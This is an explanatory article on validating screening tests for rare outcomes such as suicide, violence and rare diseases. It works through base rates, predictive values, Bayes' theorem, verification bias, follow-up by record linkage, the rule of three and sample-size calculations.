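# Validating screening tests for rare outcomes against later observed events

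## Screening tests, rare events and base rates

A screening test picks out, from a large number of cases, the few in which a particular outcome is likely. Hospitals use questionnaires to look for patients at risk of suicide, clinics use risk scores to estimate which patients will become violent, and airports scan every suitcase to find the rare one containing explosives. When the outcome is rare, most of the cases a test flags are usually false alarms, even if the test is good. Validating a screening test means checking its results against what actually happened, and for future outcomes, this requires waiting to see whether they occur.

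The *target event* is the later outcome the test is meant to predict, such as a death by suicide or a violent assault. People who validate a test count target events over a fixed *follow-up window*, such as the twelve months after screening. The *base rate* is the share of all screened cases in which the event occurs within that window. It therefore applies only to a particular population and period, and a longer window normally gives a higher rate.

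Most tests yield a score or an estimated probability rather than a yes or no. Cases at or above a set *threshold* count as positive and the rest as negative. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with the pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their illustrative figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either group. With the threshold at 30, some healthy eyes count as positive and some diseased eyes as negative. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the diseased eyes but raise more false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence, on which the two groups overlap less.

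### Diagnosis and prediction

Eye pressure helps show whether a person has glaucoma now, while whether a patient will commit a violent act after leaving hospital is a question about the future. Swets and colleagues treat both as instances of one general problem. They are right to as far as the arithmetic goes, but the difference in timing matters a good deal for validation.

A diagnosis can in principle be checked at once, because the condition is already present or absent and a slower or more expensive procedure can usually establish which. For example, a biopsy can show whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer. A prediction of suicide can be checked only by recording the test result, waiting, finding out what happened to each person, and counting the outcomes. Those outcomes also depend on events after the test, such as a lost job, a new treatment or a reconciliation, so even a perfect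 assessment of a person's state on the day of the test would lead to some wrong predictions.

Later observation sometimes helps with a diagnosis too. Maguire and Looi (2024), in *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry*, discuss anti-NMDAR encephalitis, a rare autoimmune brain disease that can look like schizophrenia. They cite a study by Kelleher and colleagues of 112 patients with a first episode of psychosis. Four had the relevant antibody in their blood, but only one of the four had the disease. The other three had normal brain recordings and spinal fluid, and none of them had neurological abnormalities three years later. The follow-up confirmed what doctors could already establish by other means, whereas follow-up is the only way to establish whether a predicted event occurred.

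### One hundred events among 100,000 people

Suppose a health service screens 100,000 people and follows all of them for a year, and 100 of them have the target event, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the event who had tested positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without the event who had tested negative. The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the event who had tested positive, which here is 5%.

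| | Event within the year | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 true positives | 4,995 false positives | 5,075 |
| Test negative | 20 missed | 94,905 true negatives | 94,925 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of this table, which group people by their known outcome. A clinician with a positive result doesn't yet know the outcome, and needs the proportion of people with positive results who have the event. This is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), and it is calculated from the top row. Of the 5,075 people with a positive result, 80 have the event, so the PPV is 1.6% and more than 98 in 100 positive results are false alarms.

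The *negative predictive value*, the share of negative cases in which no event follows, is 94,905 out of 94,925, or 99.98%. This value is high mainly because the event is rare, and 99.9% of all people, tested or not, go through the year without it. It is more informative to compare the risk before the test, about 1 in 1,000, with the risk after a negative result, about 1 in 4,700.

The PPV in this example is low because the outcome is rare, not because the test is faulty. The 5% false-positive rate applies to 99,900 people, while the 80% sensitivity applies to 100. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only 20 true positives and lift the PPV to just under 2%. Raising the PPV substantially requires cutting the false positives, and even then the gain is limited. Maguire and Looi work through a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity in 100,000 people at the same base rate, and find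 99 true positives and 999 false positives, a PPV of 9%.

### Deriving the predictive value from Bayes' theorem

The PPV need not come from a completed table. Anyone who knows the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity can calculate it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information. For a positive test result the theorem reads:

P(event | positive) = P(event) × P(positive | event) / P(positive)

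The vertical bar means "given". P(event) is the base rate and P(positive | event) is the sensitivity. The denominator is the overall probability of a positive result, which people with and without the event both contribute to:

P(positive) = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Putting the second line into the first gives the general formula:

PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

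With the figures from the example, the numerator is 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008. The denominator is 0.0008 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.05075. The quotient is 0.0158, the same 1.6% as before.

A second form of the theorem is easier to use and shows more clearly what the test contributes. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Vrieze (2016), in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of teaching slides on psychological assessment, writes it as a single multiplication:

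odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It measures how many times as often a positive result occurs in people who go on to have the event as in people who do not. Here it is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The odds of the event before the test are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies these odds by 16, giving 16 to 999, which is a probability of 16 / (16 + 999), again 1.6%. For a negative result the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, here 0.20 / 0.95 or about 0.21, so a negative result cuts the odds to about a fifth of their value before the test.

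In this form the base rate and the test are separate factors, so one can change without the other. Vrieze considers a test with 87.5% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two hypothetical clinics. In the first, 1% of patients have the disorder, and a positive result means an 8% chance of having it. In the second, the base rate is 25%, and a positive result means a 74% chance. Maguire and Looi make a similar comparison for the encephalitis blood test, using the most favourable published estimates of its accuracy, 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the general population, where about six people in a million have the disease, a positive result would mean a 0.0051% chance of having it, or about 1 in 20,000. Among patients with a first episode of psychosis, of whom about 1% have the disease, the chance is 8%. They conclude that doctors should test selected patients with suggestive symptoms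 rather than everyone with a first psychosis, as Australian and New Zealand guidelines had recommended.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one population to the next, which may not be true in practice. Maguire and Looi calculate that a second positive result on their 99% test would raise the probability of having the condition from 9% to 91%, but this holds only if the errors of the two tests are independent. If someone tests positive because of a harmless antibody that stays in the blood, a second test will probably give another false positive. Vrieze remarks that independent and valid evidence is ideal but rare.

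Because PPV depends on the base rate, a PPV reported in a published study may not apply to the wider population. Researchers often recruit equal numbers of people with and without the event, since waiting for rare events in a whole population is slow. If they tried the example test on 100 people of each kind, they would find 80 true positives and 5 false positives, an apparent PPV of 94%. The sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratio would be correct, but the PPV would be inflated because half the people in the study had the event.

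Trained professionals neglect base rates when they interpret test results. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes an informal exercise in which Eddy gave about 100 physicians a mammogram problem. The patient had a 1% risk of breast cancer before the test, which had a sensitivity of 79.2% and a specificity of 90.4%. The probability of cancer after a positive result was 7.7%, but Eddy reported that physicians neglected the base rate. More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found the same neglect, in varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one worked example from that paper, a patient has a 5% probability of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, before a scan that is 85% sensitive and 75% specific. A positive scan raises the probability only to about 15%.

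### Meehl and Rosen's condition

If a positive result is wrong 98 times in 100, one might do better without the test. The classic treatment of this problem is Meehl and Rosen (1955), *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, written when psychologists were producing many scales and cutting scores (here called thresholds) for classifying patients. Meehl and Rosen pointed out that predictions based only on past frequencies, ignoring the individual patient, are often highly accurate. By their definition, an efficient test must yield more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Nobody could tell whether most published tests did so, because, as they put it, base rates were "virtually never reported". Rosen had made a narrower version of the argument in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), which uses suicide to show the limits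 of predicting any infrequent event.

For a rare event, going by the base rate means predicting "no event" for everybody. The condition under which a test beats this policy takes only a few lines of algebra. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, supplies proofs for readers with little background in probability, where Meehl and Rosen had merely alluded to them. Write p for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. Per person screened:

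- the test makes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f errors, the missed events plus the false alarms;
- "no event for everybody" makes p errors, since it misses every event and raises no false alarms.

The test makes fewer errors when p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f < p. Cancelling the common terms leaves (1 − p)f < ps, and dividing both sides by (1 − p)s gives the condition:

p / (1 − p) > f / s

For a test to produce more true positives than false positives (a positive predictive value, or PPV, above 50%), the base odds must exceed the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity. This ratio is the reciprocal of the positive likelihood ratio.

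The example test is far from meeting this condition. Its f / s is 0.05 / 0.80, or 1 to 16, while the base odds are 1 to 999. It makes 5,015 errors (4,995 false positives and 20 missed events), and predicting "nobody" makes 100. The test is therefore right about 95.0% of people, compared with about 99.9% for predicting "nobody". For the test to be more accurate than predicting "nobody", the base rate would have to be above 1 in 17, or about 5.9%. At the existing base rate and sensitivity, the specificity would have to exceed 99.92%, which allows fewer than 80 false positives among the 99,900 people without the event.

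The condition also applies in real data with less extreme base rates. Vrieze reproduces results for the F scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long psychological questionnaire. Very high F scores can point to exaggerated symptoms. Where 45% of the people were cases, a threshold of 90 classified 82% of them all correctly, against 55% for predicting from the base rate alone. Where only 16% were cases, the same threshold classified 74% correctly, against 84% for the base rate. Raising the threshold to 100 brought the test up to 84%, exactly equal to the base rate's accuracy. This matches the inequality, since the base odds (0.16 / 0.84) and the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity were both 0.19.

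In *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, Vanderplas and Vanderplas object that gross overprediction of rare events is a problem only for tests that rely on a single index. Their counterexample is a three-variable rule that identifies 70% of the people who have the event and clears everyone who doesn't, at a base rate of 100 per 100,000. Among 100,000 people, this rule would make 30 errors, while predicting that nobody will have the event would make 100. The rule beats the base rate because it satisfies Meehl and Rosen's condition. That condition applies however many variables a rule combines, because any rule that returns a yes or a no has one sensitivity and one false-positive rate. The objection shows that combining variables could lower the false-positive rate enough, but whether an actual combination does is an empirical question.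 Just 70 false positives among the 99,900 people without the event would eliminate the rule's advantage.

### Why a test that loses to "nobody" can still be useful

The comparison with "nobody" treats every error as equally bad. This is reasonable for judging a diagnostic label but not for most screening, where a false positive might mean one unnecessary phone call and a missed event might be a death. In the example, the test catches 80 events that "nobody" would miss but raises 4,995 false alarms, so it is better than "nobody" if one miss is worse than about 62 false alarms. Whether that is true depends on what happens to people who test positive, because an unnecessary detention order is much worse than an unnecessary phone call.

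The test also identifies a group at much higher risk. People with a positive result have a 1.6% chance of the event, nearly 16 times the average for everyone screened and about 75 times the chance for people with a negative result. Predicting that nobody will have the event is more accurate, but it doesn't help a health service decide whom to call. If the service has enough staff to contact 5,075 people, choosing them at random will reach about five of the 100 who will have the event, while contacting those with a positive result will reach 80.

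A positive result can also lead to a second, more careful assessment. If that assessment had the same likelihood ratio of 16 and its errors were independent of the first test's, two positive results would mean a risk of about 20%.

### What a validation has to find out

A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a screening test is good, because a test that flags nobody can be 99.9% accurate when the outcome is rare. A validation has to address three questions, and a test can do well on any one of them while failing another.

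*Discrimination* is how well a test ranks people, so that those who go on to have the event tend to score higher than those who do not. It is usually measured with the C index, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as the AUC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold). The C index is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

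*Calibration* is how well predicted frequencies match observed ones. If a model gives a group of people a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 of them should have the event. Suppose a model assigned a 5% risk to each of the 5,075 people with a positive result. A clinic that relied on it would prepare for about 254 events among them, but only 80 would occur. The model could still rank people excellently, because reducing everyone's risk by the same factor doesn't change their order. Conversely, a model that gives all 100,000 people a risk of 0.1% predicts the total number of events exactly but can't distinguish people at higher risk from those at lower risk.

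Swets and colleagues insist on assessing the choice of threshold separately from a test's accuracy, since moving the threshold changes both kinds of error without making the evidence any better. In their breast cancer illustration, a radiologist who acts on any probability of cancer above 5% finds 80% of the cancers and gives a false alarm to 20% of the women without cancer. Acting on anything above 2% raises these figures to 95% and 50%. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, the lower threshold finds one or two more of the cancers and sends about 300 more healthy women for further examination. The better threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how common the disease is among the women screened.

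## Following up everyone who was screened

The counts for the 100,000 people in the example came from assumed figures, but a validation study has to obtain them by observation. People with a positive result usually stay in contact with the service, so the 80 true positives and 4,995 false positives are fairly easy to count. The 20 missed events are much harder to count because they are scattered among the 94,925 people who tested negative, whom nobody had a reason to see again. Sensitivity can't be calculated without that count.

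### From test result to outcome

Researchers first fix the target event and the follow-up window, since both affect the result. Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, reported how soon breast cancers appeared in women with a negative mammogram. Among women over 50, few appeared in the first two years, but in the third year the rate rose to nearly half that in the trial's control group. Among women aged 40 to 49, the rate was already nearly 40% of the control group's in the first year and nearly 70% in the second. A longer window makes the same test look worse, even though some of the extra cancers will have started growing after the mammogram and could not have been seen on it. Screening programmes usually count cancers until the next scheduled test, and one that appears in that time after a negative result is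 called an *interval cancer*.

The researchers then freeze the test, including its threshold. External validation means checking a test on cases that were not used to develop it, so *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) treats a model's predicted risks as fixed and evaluates only how well they perform. Anyone who can still move the threshold after seeing the outcomes can reach 100% sensitivity by placing it just below the lowest score among the people who had the event, but that threshold will usually miss some events in new people.

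Researchers next screen a cohort, ideally everyone who would get the test in ordinary use, and store the results before anyone knows the outcomes. They usually find the events by matching the screening records to a register of deaths, cancers or hospital admissions (*record linkage*) rather than contacting each person. For *Screen‐detected and interval colorectal cancers in England*, a national health agency matched the women in a large cohort to bowel screening records by health service number and date of birth. The researchers took the cancers from the national cancer registry and counted them for up to 24 months after both positive and negative tests.

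Records can be linked without a shared identification number. *Detection and interval cancer rates*, on Dutch mammography, describes an algorithm that looks for records with a high probability of belonging to the same woman. The cancer registry classified 94% of the breast cancers from these matches, and the screening organisations checked the rest by hand in the medical files. Linkage is also slow. *Interval cancers in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme*, which covers an earlier period, reports that researchers could link a year's screening records only from the third year after the screening, because they had to wait for the two-year interval to pass and for the registry's delays.

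A register has to be nearly complete, because an event the linkage misses is counted as a true negative. The bowel screening study *Outreach and Inreach Organized Service Screening Programs for Colorectal Cancer* used Taiwan's cancer registry, to which every hospital must report and which covers 99% of cases. The earlier Dutch study linked records region by region, so it lost some women who were treated outside the region where they were screened, and it under-reported interval cancers by about 4%. In the running example, overlooking 4% of the 20 missed events would raise the apparent sensitivity from 80% to only 80.6%, but overlooking half of them would raise it to 89%.

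*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either AI-supported reading of their mammograms or standard reading by two radiologists. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Counting these along with the cancers found at screening gave sensitivities of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If the researchers had counted only the cancers found at screening, both sensitivities would have come out as 100%.

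The Taiwanese researchers estimated sensitivity differently, by comparing the number of interval cancers with the number expected in people of the same age and sex. If cancers appear after a negative test at 30% of the expected rate, the test has found roughly the other 70%. This method gives a sensitivity of a little over 60% for women in their forties during the first year, based on the Swedish figures from 1987.

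### Problems in counting events

Some people emigrate, withdraw or change insurer before the follow-up window closes. Suppose 10% of both the positives and the negatives in the example leave right after the test, and the analyst counts all of them as having had no event. The observed events fall from 100 to 90 and the PPV from 1.6% to 1.4%. The sensitivity stays at 80%, but it would change if positives and negatives left at different rates.

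Survival analysis handles such losses by counting each person only for as long as they were under observation. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, describe an extension that gives each person a *pseudo-observation*, which stands in for the yes-or-no outcome:

pseudo-observation = N × F − (N − 1) × F without this person

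N is the number of people and F is the estimated share who have the event by the end of the window. With complete follow-up, the formula returns 1 for a person who had the event and 0 for everyone else. For someone who left early, it returns an estimate based on the people who stayed. That estimate assumes that people who leave have the same risk as those who stay, which is doubtful when, for example, a psychiatric patient stops answering letters after losing a job.

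Statisticians call death from another cause a *competing event*, because a person who dies of a heart attack can no longer die by suicide. An analyst who treats such a person as merely lost to follow-up estimates the hypothetical risk that would apply if nobody died of anything else. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* explains that competing events generally affect calibration more than discrimination. For example, suppose a model gives each of 1,000 elderly patients a 10% risk in this hypothetical sense, and other causes would by themselves kill 20% of them during the window. If both kinds of event occur independently and at a steady rate, only about 90 of the predicted 100 events will happen, although the model may rank patients just as well as before.

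When the target event is very rare, researchers often count a more common one instead. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes a study by Simon and colleagues that recorded 24,133 suicide attempts but only 1,240 suicide deaths in the 90 days after a healthcare visit. Counting attempts gives much more precise estimates because there are about 19 times as many of them, but a model that predicts attempts well may not predict deaths equally well.

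Sometimes the substitute is a different record of the same event. *German mammography screening program* used insurance claims instead of cancer registries, because linking screening units to the registries is laborious in Germany. It estimated the programme's sensitivity at about 70 to 72%, which agreed with an earlier figure from registry linkage in one German state. This agreement is some reason to trust the claims, though the two figures cover different years and regions.

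It also matters whether a study counts visits or people. Suicide risk models often score visits, and the patients in Simon and colleagues' study averaged nearly seven visits each. In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, suicide followed 710 of 3,754,137 visits in the validation data, a rate of 19 per 100,000 visits. One death counts again for every visit that falls within the window before it, so 710 may exceed the number of deaths, and the rate is not the share of patients who died. A PPV per visit is useful to a clinician who sees a flagged patient today, but a service that wants to know how many different people it must contact needs the figures per person.

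### Verification bias

Where no register exists, someone has to examine people or call them, and most of the follow-up usually goes to the positives. If the health service in the example follows all 5,075 positives but only a random 10% of the negatives, it will see on average 2 of the 20 events the test missed.

| | Everyone followed | 10% of negatives followed | Same data, negatives weighted by 10 |
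|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Missed events | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| False positives | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| True negatives | 94,905 | about 9,490 | about 94,900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 66% | 95% |

An analyst who uses only the people with a known outcome gets a sensitivity of 80 out of 82, or 98%. The specificity falls to 66% because most of the true negatives are left out of the calculation. This distortion, called *verification bias*, doesn't affect the PPV here because everyone who screened positive was followed up.

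Begg and Greenes devised the usual correction, which weights each group by the inverse of the share followed. Each followed negative here stands for ten negatives, so the two missed events count as 20. In general:

corrected sensitivity = (true positives / share of positives followed) / (true positives / share of positives followed + missed events / share of negatives followed)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which some positives also go unverified. A scan is abnormal in 100 of 500 patients, and 75 of the 100 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Weighting the biopsy results to represent all 500 patients raises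 the 50 cancers to about 67 and the 5 to 50, which gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. Without this correction, the scan would wrongly appear to be sensitive but prone to false alarms.

The weighting is right only if the negatives with follow-up are typical of all negatives. If clinicians followed the 10% they were most worried about, that group might include 10 of the 20 missed events. Multiplying by ten would give 100 missed events and a sensitivity of 44%.

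The correction can also be very unstable. A 10% sample of the negatives contains two of the 20 missed events on average, but the number varies by chance. There is a 12% chance that the sample contains none, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and a 27% chance that it contains one, which gives 89%. There is also a 13% chance that it contains four or more, which gives 67% or lower. A single patient also made a large difference in Cronin and Vickers's example, where one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

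They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people with a true AUC of 0.75. When every outcome was known, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.73 and 0.77. When only 10% of outcomes were known, mostly for people with high scores, the corrected estimates were about right on average but ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. These estimates were roughly as precise as those from a study of 100 people with complete follow-up.

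Published results have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a heart-scan study that verified only 13% of its patients found 32 missed cases, and a handful more or fewer would have changed its 65% sensitivity by about three percentage points. The correction depends on finding enough missed cases among the negatives, whatever share of the cohort is verified.

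*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a prostate cancer study that gave 403 men three screening tests and advised a biopsy for anyone positive on at least one. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had detected a lesion on his scan. The correction for verification bias infers the state of the other 220 from his result, so it would add either no cancers or 220. After the correction, the specificities rose and the sensitivities hardly changed, which suggests that his biopsy found no significant cancer. Because this result depends on one man's biopsy, it is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to verify a random sample of the negatives, which this study did not do.

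### Screening newborn babies for tyrosinemia

Weighting can't help if nobody follows up the people who tested negative. Tyrosinemia type 1 is an inherited disorder that damages the liver and often kills untreated children. It occurs in about 1 in 100,000 births. Many countries screen for it by testing a dried spot of blood for succinylacetone, a substance that builds up in affected babies. A 2017 systematic review by Stinton, Geppert and colleagues, *Newborn screening for Tyrosinemia type 1 using succinylacetone*, found ten studies of the test's accuracy.

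Five of these were case-control studies, which compared stored samples from known patients with samples from other babies. The test detected all 29 cases, and in the four studies with usable figures it gave no false positives among 34,403 controls. The other five studies described real screening programmes. Four screened 856,671 babies and found eight cases with no false positives, while the fifth screened about 500,000 and found two cases with one false positive. None of these five reported following up the babies who tested negative, so Stinton and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity, specificity or negative predictive value for them.

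Some programmes had nevertheless reported no missed cases and a sensitivity of up to 100%. Stinton and colleagues object that these programmes had only not heard of any missed cases. A programme would not hear about a child who died of liver failure at another hospital without a diagnosis. If 1 baby in 100,000 has the condition, the roughly 1.36 million babies screened should have included about 14 cases, and the programmes found 10. The difference is weak evidence of missed cases, because reported rates range from 1 in 1,846 to 1 in 781,144, but it shows how easily a few could go unnoticed. Stinton and colleagues call for studies that follow babies with a negative result for two years.

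### Why case-control studies flatter a test

Besides inflating the PPV, a case-control study can overstate the sensitivity and specificity, because its cases and controls often differ from the people the test is for. Known patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Healthy controls lack the other illnesses that can produce a false positive. In the tyrosinemia studies, the researchers also set their thresholds after the fact, and the people reading the results knew which samples came from patients. Each of the ten studies used a different threshold, ranging from 1.29 to 10 micromoles per litre, although differences between laboratory methods may explain part of that variation.

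Holtman, Berger and colleagues' *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* cites evidence that studies which recruit cases and controls from separate sources overstate the *diagnostic odds ratio* about fivefold on average. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. For the example test it is (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.05 / 0.95), or 76. A study that inflated it to 380 might report a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97.7%, which at a base rate of 0.1% would give a PPV of 3.8% instead of 1.6%. Such studies can also understate the ratio, because controls chosen for having a similar illness may test positive unusually often. Holtman and colleagues still consider these studies useful early on, since a test that fails to separate obvious cases from healthy people isn't worth pursuing.

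### Designs for rare conditions

Holtman and colleagues compare six study designs that save effort when a condition is rare, including a case-control study that draws cases and controls from separate sources. They wrote about diagnosis, where the demanding step may be a biopsy or a long interview. When a test predicts a future event, the demanding step is finding out what happened to each person.

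In a *two-phase* design, everyone takes the test, and researchers verify all the positives and a random sample of the negatives. This is the 10% scheme described above, with the sampling planned in advance. It works well when the test is cheap and verification is expensive, but it has the same weakness when the sample contains few missed events.

A *nested case-control* study suits the opposite situation, in which outcomes are easy to find and the test is expensive. Researchers follow a whole cohort, store blood samples or records from the start, and later apply the test to everyone who had the event and to a random sample of the others. In the example, testing 100 people with the event and 400 without would take 500 tests instead of 100,000. The estimate of sensitivity would be as precise as with the full cohort, but the estimate of specificity would be uncertain by about two percentage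 points either way. That uncertainty matters because, at this base rate, a specificity of 93% gives a PPV of 1.1% and one of 97% gives 2.6%. Researchers can calculate the PPV because cases and controls come from one cohort of known size, which they can't do when the two groups come from separate sources.

Researchers can also recruit more heavily from a high-risk group, such as older patients, and weight the results to represent the whole population. This *stratified* design relies on the test being equally accurate in the high-risk and low-risk groups. Researchers can hardly check this with the study's data, because few cases will come from the low-risk group.

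To compare two tests, it may be enough to verify the people who are positive on at least one. Each test's sensitivity is its number of true positives divided by the total number of people with the condition. That total is unknown because cases missed by both tests are not counted, but it is the same for both tests and cancels in the ratio of their sensitivities. Such a study can show that one test finds 20% more cases than the other, but not what share of all cases either test finds. The remaining design evaluates many tests for many conditions in one large cohort, but it is no more efficient for studying a single rare condition.

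For conditions rarer than 1 in 1,000, Holtman and colleagues consider only two options workable: a case-control study with separate sources, or a cohort drawn from the routine records of millions of people. The cohort avoids most of the bias just described, but data are missing for reasons related to the patients' health, and the analysis has to assume that everyone with the condition eventually received the right diagnosis.

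### Precision and the number of events

Following up everyone who was screened removes verification bias, but the estimate of sensitivity is still subject to chance. Its uncertainty depends on how many people have the event, however many others take part. If a test detects 8 of 10 events, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. If it detects 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%.

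These are exact intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution. The lower limit for 8 out of 10 is the sensitivity at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of detecting 8 or more, and the upper limit is the sensitivity at which it would have a 2.5% chance of detecting 8 or fewer. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 55% to 105%, although sensitivity can't exceed 100%. Whittle and colleagues warn that this approximation is unreliable in small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. They describe the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before applying the same formula, as a possible improvement. It treats 8 out of 10 as 10 out of 14 and gives about 48% to 95%.

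The Swedish mammography trial shows the same effect, despite being very large. The interval for specificity was 98.4% to 98.6%, but for sensitivity with AI it was 76.4% to 84.2%, because only about 420 of the roughly 53,000 women in that group had cancer. In the newborn programmes, a PPV of 100% based on two cases had an interval of 20% to 100%.

### The rule of three

When a study sees no event at all, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose the event has probability p in each of n independent cases. The probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

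(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so n × p is about 3 and the bound is

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 cases without an event, the rate could still be 1%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper limit after n cases without an event is about 3.7 / n.

By this rule, the newborn studies could still have missed about 10% of cases, although they detected 29 and missed none. That figure ignores the fact that their design favoured the test and pools studies that used different thresholds. A small study also can't show that a negative result is reassuring when the event is rare. If 500 people test negative and none has the event, their risk could still be 0.6%, six times the base rate in the example. It would take 3,000 negatives without an event to bring that upper bound down to the base rate,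 and more to show that a negative result lowers the risk. The same arithmetic applies when tests of an AI system find no dangerous behaviour.

### How large a validation study should be

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such numbers only as a starting point. They advise researchers to decide how precise each performance measure must be, calculate the sample size each one requires, and use the largest. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 200 events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary.

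Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. In an earlier validation, 43% did. Researchers would need 347 patients to estimate the C index and 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate, to estimate the *calibration slope*. This slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 when predictions are too extreme (high ones too high and low ones too low), and above 1 when they are too cautious. If researchers expect to lose the outcomes of 5% of patients, they would need to recruit 999.

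Those numbers don't carry over to rare events, but the formulas do. For sensitivity, Whittle and colleagues give:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × base rate)

SE is the target standard error, about a quarter of the width of the 95% interval. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% with an interval ten points wide takes about 246 events, which at a base rate of 0.1% means screening about 246,000 people. In Holtman and colleagues' example, the interval is twice as wide and the base rate is 1%, so the study needs 61 events and 6,146 children. The width has to be small relative to the value being estimated, so the limit of ten points that Whittle and colleagues suggest for all such measures would be useless for a PPV of 1.6%. The 80 true positives among 5,075 positives in the example would give an interval of about 1.2% to 2.0%.

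When the event is rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the O/E ratio (the observed number of events divided by the predicted number) is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of observed events. With 100 events, it is 0.1. If the model also predicted 100 events, the interval for the ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.22, so the model could still be off by about a fifth.

### Clustered cases

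All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten visits by one patient are not, because the same illness and circumstances lie behind all of them. If n visits come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two visits in the same group, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent visits by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

This factor is the *design effect*. It arises because each visit contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the m − 1 others in its group. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

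*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide risk models, used 15.2 million mental health visits by 1.5 million people, or about ten each. If the correlation between a person's visits were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 8 million. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample size would be 1.5 million, the number of people. The correction matters most for the events, which are far fewer than the visits. If each death in the data with 710 recorded events had followed three visits on average, there would be only about 237 deaths, and a confidence interval for the sensitivity that accounts for repeated visits could be about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats them as independent.

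Clustering weakens the rule of three in the same way. If 3,000 independent visits pass without an event, the upper bound is 0.1%. If 300 people whose risk never changed made ten visits each, the bound would be nearer 1%.

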